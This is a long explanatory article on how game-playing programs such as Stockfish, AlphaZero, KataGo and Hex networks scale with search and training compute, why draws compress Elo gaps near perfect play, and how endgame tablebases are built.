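Search adds nearly 1,600 points of strength with no change to the network. Most of that gain comes from the first thousand searches. The last tenfold increase in search adds 137 points, or about 41 per doubling.

The sizes of these steps are uncertain. Braun took the ratings of his Stockfish opponents from Meloni's chart, and at each search budget he tested two opponents, which gave estimates up to 128 points apart. The table uses the opponent against which the program scored closest to 50%. Using the easier opponent at each budget would give 495, 245 and 179 points for the last three steps, which still decline but less sharply. Braun also let the program explore 4 positions at once in the 10,000-search matches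 and 16 at once in the matches with the largest search budget. This saves time but makes each search slightly less effective, so the estimates of the later gains may be a little too low.

More search did not make up for a weaker network. Braun trained a second network, with about a thirteenth of the parameters, to imitate the first. With 100,000 searches, the smaller network reached 2873 points, less than the full network reached with 1,000.

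Leela Chess Zero, a volunteer project modelled on AlphaZero, had met a similar barrier. Cscuile (2018), in *400,000 Nodes Per Move Scaling ID 10480 [Leela's Limit Reached]*, reported that one of its networks gained only 1 to 7 points per doubling above 400,000 nodes per move. Another user doubted that the network had reached its full strength at that level, because it was playing badly in a major engine tournament with more than 800,000 nodes. Both observations can be true, because a search that keeps relying on the same wrong judgements from its network can stop improving long before the program plays perfectly.

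### Why the figures differ

Published estimates of the gain from doubling compute range from about 300 rating points to almost none. Much of this variation comes from how much compute the engine already uses, but the design of the matches also matters.

Self-play tends to exaggerate the gain. Two copies of an engine evaluate positions the same way, so they aim for the same kinds of position and differ only in how far they search. The copy with more time finds most of what the other finds and some of what it misses. Against a different engine, results also depend on differences in how the engines evaluate positions, which more time may not resolve. Schröder calls his self-play ratings "imaginary" for this reason. In his matches, Stockfish 14 gained about 70 points against itself when its time rose from one second per move to four. In the Stockfish project's one-minute games, which allow a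 similar time per move, Stockfish 14 gained 52 points against version 17 from the same fourfold increase. The openings and hardware differed, so this comparison only indicates how large the effect might be.

The choice of time control also changes the gaps between engines. Stockfish 17.1 is rated nearly 3800 on lists for blitz games and about 3600 on lists for longer ones. Kominek (2026), in *Real engine ELO*, argues that neither rating is wrong, because the lists cover separate pools of players and fast games make differences between engines more visible. Rating lists also can't show how much extra time improves play in general, because every engine on the list gets it. When testers on the CEGT rating list gave each side five times as long, Stockfish 9's rating rose by 5 points and Houdini 6's fell by 17. Both engines surely played better with more time, but their ratings measure only whether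 they improved more or less than their rivals.

Doubling the number of processor cores strengthens an engine less than doubling their speed or its thinking time, because threads searching in parallel repeat some of each other's work. In older tests by the Stockfish project, eight threads were 179 points stronger than one in one-minute games, while a single thread given eight times as long gained 218 points. More recently, the project found that in the longest games it measured, 64 threads needed about twice as many nodes in total as a single thread to play equally well. The ratio was higher in shorter games.

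Small differences are also hard to measure. The Stockfish team says an accurate comparison at this level typically takes tens of thousands of games, but several of the long-game figures above come from 100 or 200.

Kai Laskos had often posted rules of thumb about doublings, and had predicted that a doubling would gain Komodo nothing in self-play at a rating of 3700 to 3800. In 2020 he wrote in *Doubling of time control* that he would no longer give a general figure, because the gain depends on the openings, the opponents and the rating formula.

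### Whether the curve is straight

Over a wide range of computing power, a single engine gains less strength from later doublings than from earlier ones. This is true of Houdini 3, Komodo 9.3, Stockfish 13 and Braun's program, whether the tester counts seconds or nodes. Over a limited range, each doubling can add roughly the same strength, as it does for Fruit between one second and sixteen, and that range is wider for weaker engines than for strong ones.

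Thompson and colleagues drew a line through six decades of chess engines, with ratings rising 73 points per doubling of computing power. The line looks straighter than it would for a single engine because programmers kept replacing old engines with new ones that played better on the same number of nodes. The slope therefore fairly summarizes how ratings and computing power rose together, but it poorly predicts how much an existing engine would gain from more hardware. Stockfish 14 gained an average of only 28 points per doubling as its thinking time increased from one second to sixteen.

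Draws cause part of the bend. In the one-minute balanced games against version 17, each doubling of Stockfish 14's time cut version 17's ratio of won to lost pairs by a factor of about 3.3. This factor was no smaller for the third doubling than for the first two, even though the Elo gain fell by half. Measured by decisive results, the returns in these games are still close to logarithmic, although each doubling had a larger effect in the ten-second games.

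## Training against search in Go, Hex and other games played by neural networks

Most of the chess measurements vary only the search compute of a finished engine. Developers can also strengthen a program that relies on a neural network by training the network for longer or making it larger. Experiments with such programs can therefore measure how much training compute and search compute each add to playing strength, and how much of one can replace the other.

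### The AlphaZero loop

AlphaZero's search relies on a neural network for its move probabilities and position values. At first the network's weights are random, so both are useless. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how the network improves in AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that preceded AlphaZero in 2017:

1. The program plays against itself. Before each move it runs a Monte Carlo tree search of 1,600 simulations.
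2. The program records each move's share of the search's visits and uses these shares to choose its move.
3. When the game ends, the program labels every position in it with the result.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities move towards the visit shares and its values towards the results.
5. The adjusted network guides the search in the next round of games.

For each position, training reduces the quantity

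(z − v)² − Σ π(a) · log p(a) + c‖θ‖²,

where z is the result of the game (+1 or −1), v the network's value, π(a) the share of visits that move a received and p(a) the probability the network gave it. The last term keeps the weights θ small.

In Braun's example, the network may at first prefer a move that wins a pawn. The search finds a dangerous reply and shifts its visits to a safer move, and training then teaches the network to favour the safer move before any search. The next search starts from this better guess and can find subtler problems. The game results matter too, because they tie the values to the rules of the game. Without them, the network would learn only from its own estimates.

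AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. After 36 hours it overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to 0. Silver, Hubert and colleagues then applied the method to chess and shogi in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017).

Most of the training compute in this loop goes into searching in advance. In Neumann and Gros's experiments, the network evaluated about 2,000 positions during self-play for each one it learned from. Training stores the results of those searches in the network's weights, where they help in every later game. A search during play helps only with the position on the board, but it can work out details that a general impression would miss.

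### Go with and without search

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues tested a larger AlphaGo Zero network, trained for a longer run of 40 days, with and without search. Without search, it was rated 3,055, nearly as strong as the first AlphaGo, which was rated 3,144 and had beaten the European champion using 176 graphics processors. Five seconds of search per move raised the new program's rating by 2,130 points, to 5,185.

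The best measurements at small amounts of search come from KataGo, a free Go program that learns by a similar loop. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) estimated KataGo's strength in preparation for attacking it. Compared with the network without search, 8 playouts per move added about 325 rating points and 512 playouts added about 1,762. The ratings of weaker and stronger KataGo networks rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the visits, at similar slopes. The paper also collected ratings for a copy of AlphaZero and for Pachi, an older Go program, at different amounts of search.

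| Program | Search per move | Elo gain | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo | none to 8 playouts | 325 | 108 |
| KataGo | 8 to 512 playouts | 1,437 | 240 |
| AlphaZero copy | 800 to 16,000 simulations | 1,040 | 241 |
| Pachi | 10,000 to 100,000 simulations | 638 | 192 |
| AlphaGo Zero | none to about 20,000 simulations | 2,130 | 149 |

The AlphaGo Zero row assumes that the larger network searched as fast as the one in the three-day run, which needed about 0.4 seconds for 1,600 simulations. The larger network was probably slower, which would make the gain per doubling slightly higher.

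These slopes are two to three times as steep as the historical fit across Go programs, which rises about 74 points per doubling of compute. At that rate, 512 times the compute would add only about 670 points.

One reason is that the KataGo curve includes only the compute used for search. A single evaluation by the network takes about 33 billion arithmetic operations, and training it took the equivalent of at least 15,881 days on one V100 graphics processor. Wang and colleagues put the network without search at the level of a weak professional. The curve therefore starts high and covers less than a thousandfold increase in compute, all of it used to examine more positions. The historical line also includes the improvement from beginner level, and part of the added compute went into doing more computation per evaluation.

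Changes of method can also flatten a line fitted to the strength and hardware of different programs. AlphaGo Zero was 1,446 Elo points stronger than the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, although it ran on 4 of Google's TPU chips and the older program ran on 48. Much of the improvement came from a better network design, but including both programs in the fit would make computing power seem to matter less.

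KataGo's ratings come from games among its own networks, a method that exaggerated the value of search in chess. Wang and colleagues' estimate of KataGo's rating on a human scale is less certain than the gains, because it depends on a chain of comparisons between programs and on an assumption about how often one of those programs would beat the best player.

### Hex, measured from perfect play

In Hex, researchers can measure how far a program is from perfect play, which Elo gains in Go don't show. Two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells. The first to connect their own two sides wins, and there are no draws. A program called MoHex plays perfectly on boards of up to 9×9 cells, so researchers can compare other programs with it.

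Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, used Hex because its difficulty is easy to change. He trained about 200 AlphaZero networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The networks ranged from one layer with a single neuron to eight layers with 1,024 neurons each. He saved 2,800 snapshots during training and played each against the others for the same board size, with 1,024 games per pair and about 700 million games overall. He then played the best networks against MoHex, which they matched in strength, and set perfect play to zero on the rating scale.

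For each amount of training compute, Jones took the highest rating that any network had reached. The resulting curve is flat at first, while the networks still play almost at random. It then rises in a straight line against the logarithm of compute and becomes flat again at perfect play. He fitted all the boards together with

lower plateau = 570 − 270 · n,

incline = 510 · log₁₀ C − 430 · n − 4,400,

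where n is the length of the board's side and C the training compute in arithmetic operations. The predicted rating follows the incline, except that it never falls below the lower plateau or rises above zero.

Each step up in board size lowers the incline by 430 points, so a network needs 10^(430/510), or about 7, times as much training compute to make up the difference and reach perfect play. Training a network to play perfectly on the 9×9 board took a little under three hours on one consumer graphics card. If the trend continued, an 11×11 board would take about 49 times as long, or six days. Jones found that fits to the small boards predicted the curves for larger ones well, but he could not test the trend beyond 9×9 because he had no perfect opponent for those boards.

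Some of the other figures in the paper are inconsistent. Jones writes that with each step in board size, the compute needed to improve on random play grows fourfold and the gap between random and perfect play grows by 500 points. The fitted parameters imply increases of about twofold and 270 points per step. The 270-point figure is more consistent with the roughly 2,000 points that separate random from perfect play on his 9×9 board.

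On the straight part of the curve, ten times the training compute adds 510 points, and a doubling adds 154. Jones summarizes this as a player with twice the compute winning about two thirds of the time, and he compares it to a toy model he credits to Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. In this model, each player draws as many random numbers as they have compute, and the highest number wins, so a player with twice as many draws wins two thirds of the time. Hex might work similarly, with more compute giving a player more strategies to choose from, but Jones acknowledges that the resemblance may be chance. The fitted slope is also steeper than the toy model implies, since a 154-point lead corresponds to winning 71% of games. When he instead rated the networks by their games against one top network, he got 600 points per tenfold increase in compute.

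### The exchange rate between training and search

All these Hex networks searched 64 nodes per move. Jones then took snapshots of the networks trained on the 9×9 board and varied their search from 1 to 512 nodes. A network with ten times the training compute could reach the same rating with about one fifteenth of the search, down to a minimum of one node.

Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training and was surprised that one could replace the other so easily. His explanation is that search has to find a good move for only one position, while training has to improve the network's play across all positions.

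Whether to add training or search depends on how often the program will play. Perfect play on the 9×9 board needed about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations of training, according to the fitted curve. A network capable of it used about 500,000 operations per evaluation, so a move with a 64-node search took 32 million. Training therefore used as many operations as 500 million moves. Someone who wants to play a few games can multiply the search by 15 with little extra computation, but longer training makes more sense for a program that will play billions of moves.

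The rate of 10 to 15 is an average over networks of different strengths. In *Trading off compute in training and inference*, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) repeated and extended the Hex experiment for the research group Epoch AI. They found that ten times the training compute could replace slightly more than 40 times the search in weak networks, while in strong networks it took 40 times the training compute to replace about 13 times the search. Larger networks alone did not get past a rating of about −500, so more search became necessary, and near perfect play the trade-off disappeared. Training thus replaces search much more easily while a program still makes general mistakes than when its remaining mistakes depend on the details of a position.

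Writers on AI policy have applied these results to language models, which can use extra compute on a question by writing more text before they answer. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* cites Jones, along with Villalobos and Atkinson, for the estimate that ten times the compute per task often helps as much as three to ten times the compute in pre-training. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* compares two models that reached the same score on GPQA-diamond, a set of difficult science questions. One used 111,300 tokens (pieces of text), while the other, which had a tenth of the training compute, needed 1.6 million, or about 14 times as many. This ratio is close to Jones's 15, but that may be a coincidence, because a smaller model usually needs less compute for each token.

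### Connect Four and Pentago

Neumann and Gros kept search fixed and compared two ways of using more training compute. They trained networks of different sizes for 10,000 steps each, long enough that further training would have added little. They also looked for the strongest network at each level of training compute. They repeated each training run six times and rated 1,326 trained programs in Connect Four and 714 in Pentago.

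| What increases | Game | Exponent of strength | Elo per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network size | Connect Four | 0.88 | 352 |
| Network size | Pentago | 0.87 | 348 |
| Training compute | Connect Four | 0.55 | 220 |
| Training compute | Pentago | 0.55 | 220 |

Training compute has the lower exponent because a larger network takes more compute to run in every self-play game. The two exponents also determine the best network size for a given amount of compute. If strength grows as N^0.88 with size N and as C^0.55 with compute C, the best size grows as C^(0.55/0.88), or about C^0.62. Ten times the compute therefore warrants a network about four times as large. The sizes of the best networks that Neumann and Gros found for each amount of compute closely matched this prediction. They also found that training should end long before a network stops improving, because a larger network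 would make better use of the remaining compute.

The exponents for Connect Four and Pentago are nearly identical, even though a player has at most 7 moves to choose from in Connect Four and up to 288 in Pentago. Neumann and Gros don't know why the training exponent for Hex, about 1.3, is so much higher. The cause could be the game itself, or that Jones made his networks both deeper and wider while they only made theirs wider.

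If the Connect Four and Pentago relation applied to Go and chess, the networks in AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero would have been up to a hundred times too small for their training budgets. Neumann and Gros are cautious about this because the games and network designs differ. A small network also has an advantage in play, because it can examine more positions in the same time. Neumann and Gros tested this in Connect Four by giving every program the same compute per move. Larger networks played better up to a certain size, then got worse because they could run too few simulations, so the best size for a network depends on how much search it will do as well as on its training budget.

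### Chess networks without search

In chess, several groups have tried to train networks that need no search during play. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) used Stockfish 16 to evaluate every legal move in the positions of 10 million human games, spending 50 milliseconds on each move, and trained networks to predict the 15 billion resulting evaluations. In play, the network evaluates each legal move once and the program chooses the one rated highest. The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a rating of 2299 in a tournament among engines, about 410 points below Stockfish at the settings used to produce the training data.

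The tournament also included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, each with and without search.

| Program | Highest move probability | Best value after one move | 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Using the values in the middle column is already a very short search, because it means evaluating the position after each legal move, or roughly 30 positions. Compared with the move probabilities alone, 400 simulations added 693 points to AlphaZero and 566 to Leela. That is 80 and 65 points per doubling of simulations, much less than in Go.

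Larger networks helped less than search did. In the tournament, the network with 270 million parameters was 274 points stronger than one with 9 million. *CHSM8* (2026) rates the same networks from a larger set of games against other opponents and finds a difference of only 97 points. In those ratings, the networks with 136 million and 270 million parameters were equally strong, within the margin of error.

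Ruoss and colleagues call their largest network grandmaster-level because it was rated 2895 in fast online games against people. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) consider "grandmaster" too strong for any of these networks. Online ratings run well above ratings from in-person games, and nobody has tested the networks in long games.

Chess puzzles also make networks that play without search look stronger than they are. The 270-million-parameter network solved 95.4% of the tournament study's puzzles and AlphaZero with 400 simulations solved 95.6%, although AlphaZero was 171 points stronger in play. *Stop Regressing* (2024) reports that a better training method closed such a network's gap to AlphaZero with search, but only on puzzles. When Miłosz and colleagues trained one of Leela's networks further on puzzles alone, it solved more of them but lost about 260 points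 of playing strength.

Their main experiment removed search from the training loop as well. They took the same Leela network, which had originally learned from games played with search, and trained it briefly on games against itself without search. After about 2,000 training steps, it solved 94.9% of the puzzles, up from 93.9%, but its playing strength was at most slightly higher.

Search can also help networks trained by other methods. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests networks trained with a method called KLENT on two-player games. The networks became stronger as the number of search simulations during play rose from 0 to 800, with their weights unchanged.

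### Whether Go shows a ceiling

Go has almost no draws, because White usually receives compensation for moving second that includes half a point. Draws therefore can't explain a narrowing rating gap between two Go programs, as they can in chess. If programs came close to perfect play, the same colour would win nearly every game, and two programs that played each opening twice with colours reversed would win one game each. Jones's best networks matched MoHex in Hex this way.

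The available measurements show no such ceiling in Go. The AlphaZero copy still gained about 240 points per doubling between 800 and 16,000 simulations, though the gain per doubling may shrink at higher counts. To estimate the strength of an older KataGo network at 80,000 visits, Wang and colleagues extended its curve from 1,600 visits and added about 834 points, or 148 per doubling. This extrapolated gain is smaller than KataGo's 240 per doubling at low visit counts, but it is still large.

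We cannot tell from a steady rise in ratings how close a program is to perfect play. In both Connect Four and Hex, ratings rose at a constant rate until the networks played almost perfectly, so a Go program could also be close to perfect play with little sign of it in its ratings. KataGo certainly does not play perfectly, though, because Wang and colleagues' attacking program won 72% of its games against it even when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move.

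## How draws take over as play approaches perfection

If perfect play in chess leads to a draw, as most experts expect, two perfect players would draw every game. Chess players should therefore draw more often as they improve, and they do. When Wilhelm Steinitz beat Johannes Zukertort in 1886 to become the first world champion, 75% of their 20 games had a winner. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) reports that less than 25% of the slow games in Magnus Carlsen's five championship matches had a winner, and attributes the change to modern players making far fewer mistakes.

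In a simple model of chess, the starting position is a draw and each player has a probability p of making a losing mistake at some point in the game. Neither player makes such a mistake in a fraction (1 − p)² of games, which end in a draw. If p is 50%, 25% of games are draws, as in 1886. If p is 10%, 81% are draws, and if p is 1%, 98% are. Two players who both cut p from 10% to 1% become far better at chess, but their draw rate rises by only 17 percentage points. The model ignores mistakes that the opponent fails to punish, so it gives only a rough idea of the error rate.

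### Correspondence chess with engines

Correspondence chess players probably come closest to perfect play. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) lets them use engines, and in its world championship finals each player has 50 days for every ten moves.

Before engines were strong enough to help, these events produced clear winners. Hans Berliner won the fifth championship, played from 1965 to 1968, by three points, with 12 more wins than losses. Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, recalls winning a North American event in 1996 with nine more wins than losses. When he later checked his old games with neural-network engines, he found serious errors in almost all of them.

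The results tables for ICCF's *World Championship 24 Final* and *World Championship 29 Final* show how the draw rate rose as engines improved. The last column below gives the result of applying the simple model to each draw rate.

| Event | Games | Draws | Draw rate | Losing mistakes per player per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24th final, from 2009 | 136 | 101 | 74% | 14% |
| 29th final, from 2015 | 136 | 123 | 90% | 5% |
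| 32nd final, from 2020 | 136 | 119 | 88% | 6% |
| 32nd final without the last-placed player | 120 | 116 | 97% | 2% |

The winner of the 24th final had six more wins than losses, and the winner of the 29th had three more.

Edwards won the 32nd final on tie-break with two wins and 14 draws. Steffen Bock, who finished last, lost 13 of the 17 decisive games, apparently for reasons that had little to do with chess. In *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*, a US Chess forum member ran a couple of Bock's lost games through Stockfish and found the final positions even. Only four of the 120 games that didn't involve Bock had a winner. Edwards won one of these after his opponent made a clerical error, and The Spectator counts only one of the 120 as an ordinary decisive game.

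In the 33rd final, all 55 games finished by late November 2023 were draws, according to *ICCF World Championship 33 Final* (Uski, 2023). Aleksandr Dronov, a three-time champion, died on 7 December, and by the end of the month the table showed nine wins. In the lichess.org thread *ELO rating*, a member attributes all the decisive games in the event to his death. Ten players shared the title in 2025, which would fit if each opponent with an unfinished game against Dronov received a win and all other games were drawn.

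Draws on this scale make it hard to run a competition. In the thread about the 33rd final, Uri Blass pointed to another ICCF event that was supposed to send its winner and runner-up to a world final. All its finished games were draws and only one game was still in progress, so at least one of the two places would have to go to someone who had won nothing. *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) puts the draw rate at around 98% in many tournaments by November 2025. In the simple model, that corresponds to each player making a losing mistake in one game out of a hundred.

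It is unclear how much the people in these events still add to their engines. Edwards (2023), in *Human Champion of Computer Chess*, denies that he won because he had the best computers and says that the new ideas in his recent games were inspired by humans and checked by computers. His results in the final are weak evidence for this, since one of his two wins came from the clerical error and the other was against Bock. On lichess, one member pointed to decisive games in the qualifying events as a sign that weaker human partners lose with the same engines. Another replied that the example came from 2017 to 2020, before engines reached their current strength.

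### Engine matches from balanced openings

Engines on their own also draw nearly every game from the normal starting position. The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) usually avoids this by choosing openings that favour one side, but its 26th season included a bonus event in which Stockfish played Leela Chess Zero from the starting position. According to a post in the forum thread *Chess is a Draw* (Blass, 2024), all 100 games were drawn. This result is compatible with a long-run rate of decisive games of up to about 3% if the games were independent, and with a higher rate if the engines often repeated the same lines.

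Stockfish's developers had the same problem when comparing new versions with old ones. According to the lichess thread, they stopped using balanced openings in their regression tests when they released version 16 in June 2023, because so few games were decisive that the tests wasted computing time.

A member of that thread also claims that, at three minutes a move from balanced positions, Stockfish must face an engine more than 200 points below the top of TCEC's rating list to win even occasionally. A 200-point Elo lead should give an expected score of 0.76, but the list mostly reflects games from unbalanced openings, and the same difference in skill produces almost no wins from balanced ones.

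The same member adds that Stockfish would beat an engine rated 300 points below it much more often than it would lose to one rated 300 points above it. The Elo formula gives the stronger side the same expected score in both matches. But an engine close to perfect play makes so few losing mistakes that even a much better opponent has almost nothing to exploit. When another member predicted that a future engine would "always beat" a present one, someone asked whether two wins and 998 draws would count. That result corresponds to a lead of 0.7 Elo points.

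### Why Elo differences shrink

The small ratings follow directly from how draws count. If W is the share of games a side wins and D the share it draws, its expected score is E = W + D/2, and its lead in Elo points is

400 · log₁₀(E / (1 − E)).

A side that wins 2% of its games and draws the other 98% scores 0.02 + 0.49 = 0.51, a lead of about 7 Elo points. It already wins every decisive game, so it can only extend that lead by drawing less often. The largest possible lead at a draw rate D is 400 · log₁₀((2 − D)/D), which is 191 points at a 50% draw rate, 35 at 90%, and 7 at 98%. An engine that draws nearly all its games could therefore eliminate every remaining losing mistake and gain only a few points.

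A 7-point lead can also arise in many other ways. For example, a side that wins 51% of its games and loses 49% has the same score of 0.51. Elo ratings don't record how a score divides into wins and draws, so the *Elo Win Probability Calculator*, an online tool, has to estimate the chance of a draw separately, using the two players' ratings and an assumption about the value of the first move or of a draw.

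Normalized Elo is a measure that takes this division into account. It divides the lead in score by the standard deviation of a single game's result, σ, which measures how much results vary from game to game:

normalized Elo = (800 / ln 10) · (E − 0.5) / σ, where σ² = W + D/4 − E².

The factor 800/ln 10, or about 347, makes normalized Elo agree with ordinary Elo for two nearly equal players who never draw. Draws reduce σ, since most games then have the same result, and a small lead stands out more clearly. The number of games n after which the lead equals two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out chance, is

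n = (2σ / (E − 0.5))².

All the sides in this table score 0.51 and lead by 7 ordinary Elo points.

| Wins | Draws | Losses | Normalized Elo | Games needed for two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0% | 49% | 7 | 10,000 |
| 26% | 50% | 24% | 10 | 5,000 |
| 6% | 90% | 4% | 22 | 1,000 |
| 3% | 96% | 1% | 35 | 400 |
| 2% | 98% | 0% | 50 | 200 |

In the last row, the average result is 0.01 points above a tie, and the standard deviation of a single game's result is 0.07 points. Without draws, the standard deviation would be 0.5 points, so detecting the same lead would take about 50 times as many games.

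The figure of 200 games is slightly too low, because a match of that length would produce only about four wins and no losses. If two players are equal, a given one of them has a 1 in 16 chance of winning all four decisive games, which is too high to rule out luck. The chance of winning six out of six is 1 in 64, but at this rate six wins would take about 300 games.

Stockfish's developers call a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws a convincing win. Ordinary Elo puts the lead at about 60 points, and normalized Elo puts it at about 139. The result is four standard errors from a tie after only 100 games, so normalized Elo fits the developers' description better than ordinary Elo does. However, normalized Elo measures how easily a match reveals a difference in strength, and a large value does not mean that the stronger side will win often.

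Ratings can also ignore draws. Blass (2021), in *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?*, suggests treating a draw as an unfinished game, with the players starting again until one wins. Larry Kaufman, who helped develop the engine Komodo, replied that this method is called WILO, short for wins and losses. A side that wins 3% of games and loses 1% would lead by 191 points on this scale. A side that wins 2% and never loses would have no finite rating, although its overall score is the same. WILO shows differences that draws hide, but when almost all games are draws, it depends entirely on the few that are not.

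### Openings that favour one side

Most engine testers now deal with draws by playing pairs of games, with colours reversed, from openings that favour White or Black. They look for positions close to the boundary between a draw and a win, where a small mistake by either side can change the result.

Stockfish's evaluation scale makes such positions easy to find. An evaluation of 1.0 means the favoured side has a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent, while 0.0 means an almost certain draw. The developers fitted this scale to games that version 15.1 played against itself, with one minute per side plus 0.6 seconds a move. They expect the draw rate at 0.0 to get closer to 100% as engines improve.

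Suppose an engine wins 60% of its games when it has the favoured side of such an opening, its opponent wins 40% when it has that side, and the rest are draws. The stronger engine then scores 0.80 with the favoured side and 0.30 with the other, for an average of 0.55 and a lead of 35 points. From balanced openings, the same two engines might draw 98% of their games, which would put them at most 7 points apart. In the Stockfish project's tests, doubling the thinking time gained 42 points with unbalanced openings, up from 12 before the change.

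This shows that engines that always draw from the starting position still differ in skill. It also shows that they still make mistakes in harder positions, because two perfect players would tie every pair of games, with two draws or one win each. Unbalanced openings therefore make it possible to distinguish between stronger engines, but they would stop working if play near the boundary became perfect too. When engines of similar strength play an opening that favours one side too much, they already win one game each.

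Correspondence players are trying the same approach. A post in Uski's thread *ICCF tries to value draws* (2025) describes a new ICCF event for players rated around 2500 that uses openings like TCEC's. Harvey Williamson, a participant, welcomed a tournament that would not be almost all draws.

### Changing the rules or the scoring

Chess960, or Fischer Random chess, shuffles the starting position so that players can't rely on openings analysed for decades, which should lead to more mistakes in games between people. Engines don't need that preparation, and the shuffle doesn't make a small advantage easier to convert into a win. KSzGK's *70th ICCF Jubilee Chess 960 World Cup (server) final* describes an event in which seven players met each other twice between August 2022 and June 2026. The organisers needed an additional tie-break to settle the standings, a rule they had added in advance that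 favours the lower-rated player. The tie suggests that shuffling alone doesn't solve the problem of draws when players have engines and plenty of time, though a single final with 42 games is weak evidence.

Former world champion Vladimir Kramnik has proposed chess without castling, the move that brings a king to safety behind its pawns. Kings remain exposed for longer, so players face more positions in which one mistake loses. As with Chess960, a higher share of decisive games would show that the positions are harder to play, but not that perfect play leads to a win.

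Venceslav Rutar, a retired physicist from Slovenia, proposes scoring draws differently without changing the rules of play. Under his system, a win counts 5–0. In a draw, the side with more material gets 3 points and the other gets 1, or each gets 2 if material is equal. For example, a rook against a knight is usually a draw with good defence, but the player with the rook would get 3 points instead of the same score as the opponent. Results could then reflect advantages too small to win a game.

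A test of the system began on 15 November 2025, with 13 players and 78 games. Ten were correspondence grandmasters, and Rutar donated $2,000 in prize money. Nickel, who helped organise the test, says the new scores serve as a tie-breaker and that the test should also show whether they change how people play. He expected the first results to take months, and recent correspondence world finals have lasted two to three years.

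Among the readers who objected to Nickel's article, one posting as mc1483 pointed out that the side with less material sometimes has the better position. He also feared that players would give up on sacrifices and gambits, which trade material for an attack, and would draw even more. Karsten Müller, a grandmaster and endgame specialist, found earlier tests promising and expected fewer equal draws than is usual in top correspondence chess. Rutar himself expects the system to significantly increase the advantage of moving first. An equal draw would then be a success for Black, and White would have a reason to avoid dull openings.

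Rutar's expectation also suggests that graded draws would not separate perfect players. If perfect play let White keep an extra pawn until the end of a drawn game, for example, White would score 3–1 every time. Fewer games would end 2–2, but two perfect players who each had White once would still tie overall.

### Do the draws prove that chess is a draw?

Near-universal draws are expected if the starting position is a draw and the players rarely make losing mistakes. If White had a forced win and present engines played nearly perfectly, White would win most games instead. But there could still be a forced win that all the engines miss.

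Opponents in these events could easily miss the same win, because their play is not independent. Uski joked that the 33rd correspondence final had 17 versions of Stockfish playing. If Stockfish misjudges a position, both players may trust its evaluation and miss the winning plan. The match between Stockfish and Leela is better evidence, since the two programs search in different ways. However, Stockfish's developers train its network on data from the Leela project, so the two may share some misjudgements.

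Edwards gives examples of wins that engines of the time overlooked. In one opening, both a published book and the engines favoured castling, which led to an endgame with an extra pawn that White could not win. Edwards moved his rook instead and reached an endgame that he won. In 2017, he played a bishop move against the Russian correspondence champion Evgeny Lobanov that people and machines had missed because it appeared to lose a piece at low search depth. He thinks engines are still weak at long-term plans when the pawns are locked. A forced win from the starting position could depend on such a plan.

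There is good evidence against a hidden win, though. If White had one, stronger engines should find more of it, and White's share of wins should eventually rise. So far, decisive games have instead become rarer as engines have improved. Engines now find wins that their predecessors missed, but these have not given White an advantage from the starting position that other engines cannot defend against. This evidence does not rule out a win so deep that no program has come close to it.

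Few people now expect a forced win for White. Berliner believed that White should win by starting with the queen's pawn, but in *Chess is a Draw*, Jef Kaan argues that he was wrong and that the evidence for a draw is overwhelming. Kaan examined many computer games that White had won, and says he could always improve Black's moves enough to reach a draw. This is a useful check, but he had to judge the improved games without knowing the exact value of the positions. If he relied on engines for this, their errors could have affected his results.

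No one has proved even the weaker claim that White can at least draw. Kaan argued that it follows from the fact that White moves first. Blass replied with a symmetrical position in which each side has a king and two pawns and whoever has to move loses. Chess players can't pass, so moving first is not always an advantage. Blass doubts that anyone will prove in the next ten years that White can force at least a draw, let alone that Black can too.

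The result of perfect play also depends on the rules for draws. In the 32nd final, Edwards spent dozens of moves manoeuvring against Sergey Osipov to force Black's pawns forward. He believed he could force the next pawn to advance, but it would take more than 50 moves, and a player can claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. He had to try another plan, and the game ended in a draw after 119 moves.

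## Checking experts and engines against exact answers

The evidence that chess is a draw comes mostly from engines, which may share one another's mistakes. For every position with seven pieces or fewer, kings included, programmers have computed the result of perfect play and stored it in endgame tablebases. Checking against these exact results shows how often experts and engines make mistakes, and how fast the mistakes disappear with more search.

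### Working backwards from checkmate

An engine searches forward from the position on the board, but a program that builds a tablebase starts from the end of the game. For one set of pieces, such as king and queen against king, it works as follows:

1. It lists every legal arrangement of the pieces, once with White to move and once with Black to move.
2. It marks every checkmate as lost for the side to move.
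3. It marks a position as won if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
4. It marks a position as lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until nothing changes. Whatever remains is a draw.

The round in which the program marks a position gives the distance to mate. Captures and pawn promotions lead to other sets of pieces, so the program needs the tables for those sets first.

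A table for king and queen against king covers at most 37,200 arrangements of the pieces. The black king needs only ten squares, because every other square is a mirror image or rotation of one of them. The white king then has at most 60 squares and the queen at most 62. The table stores most arrangements twice, once for each side to move. Each additional piece multiplies the number of positions in a table by about 60. The number of possible sets of pieces also grows, so all the tables together grow by a factor of around 100 per piece.

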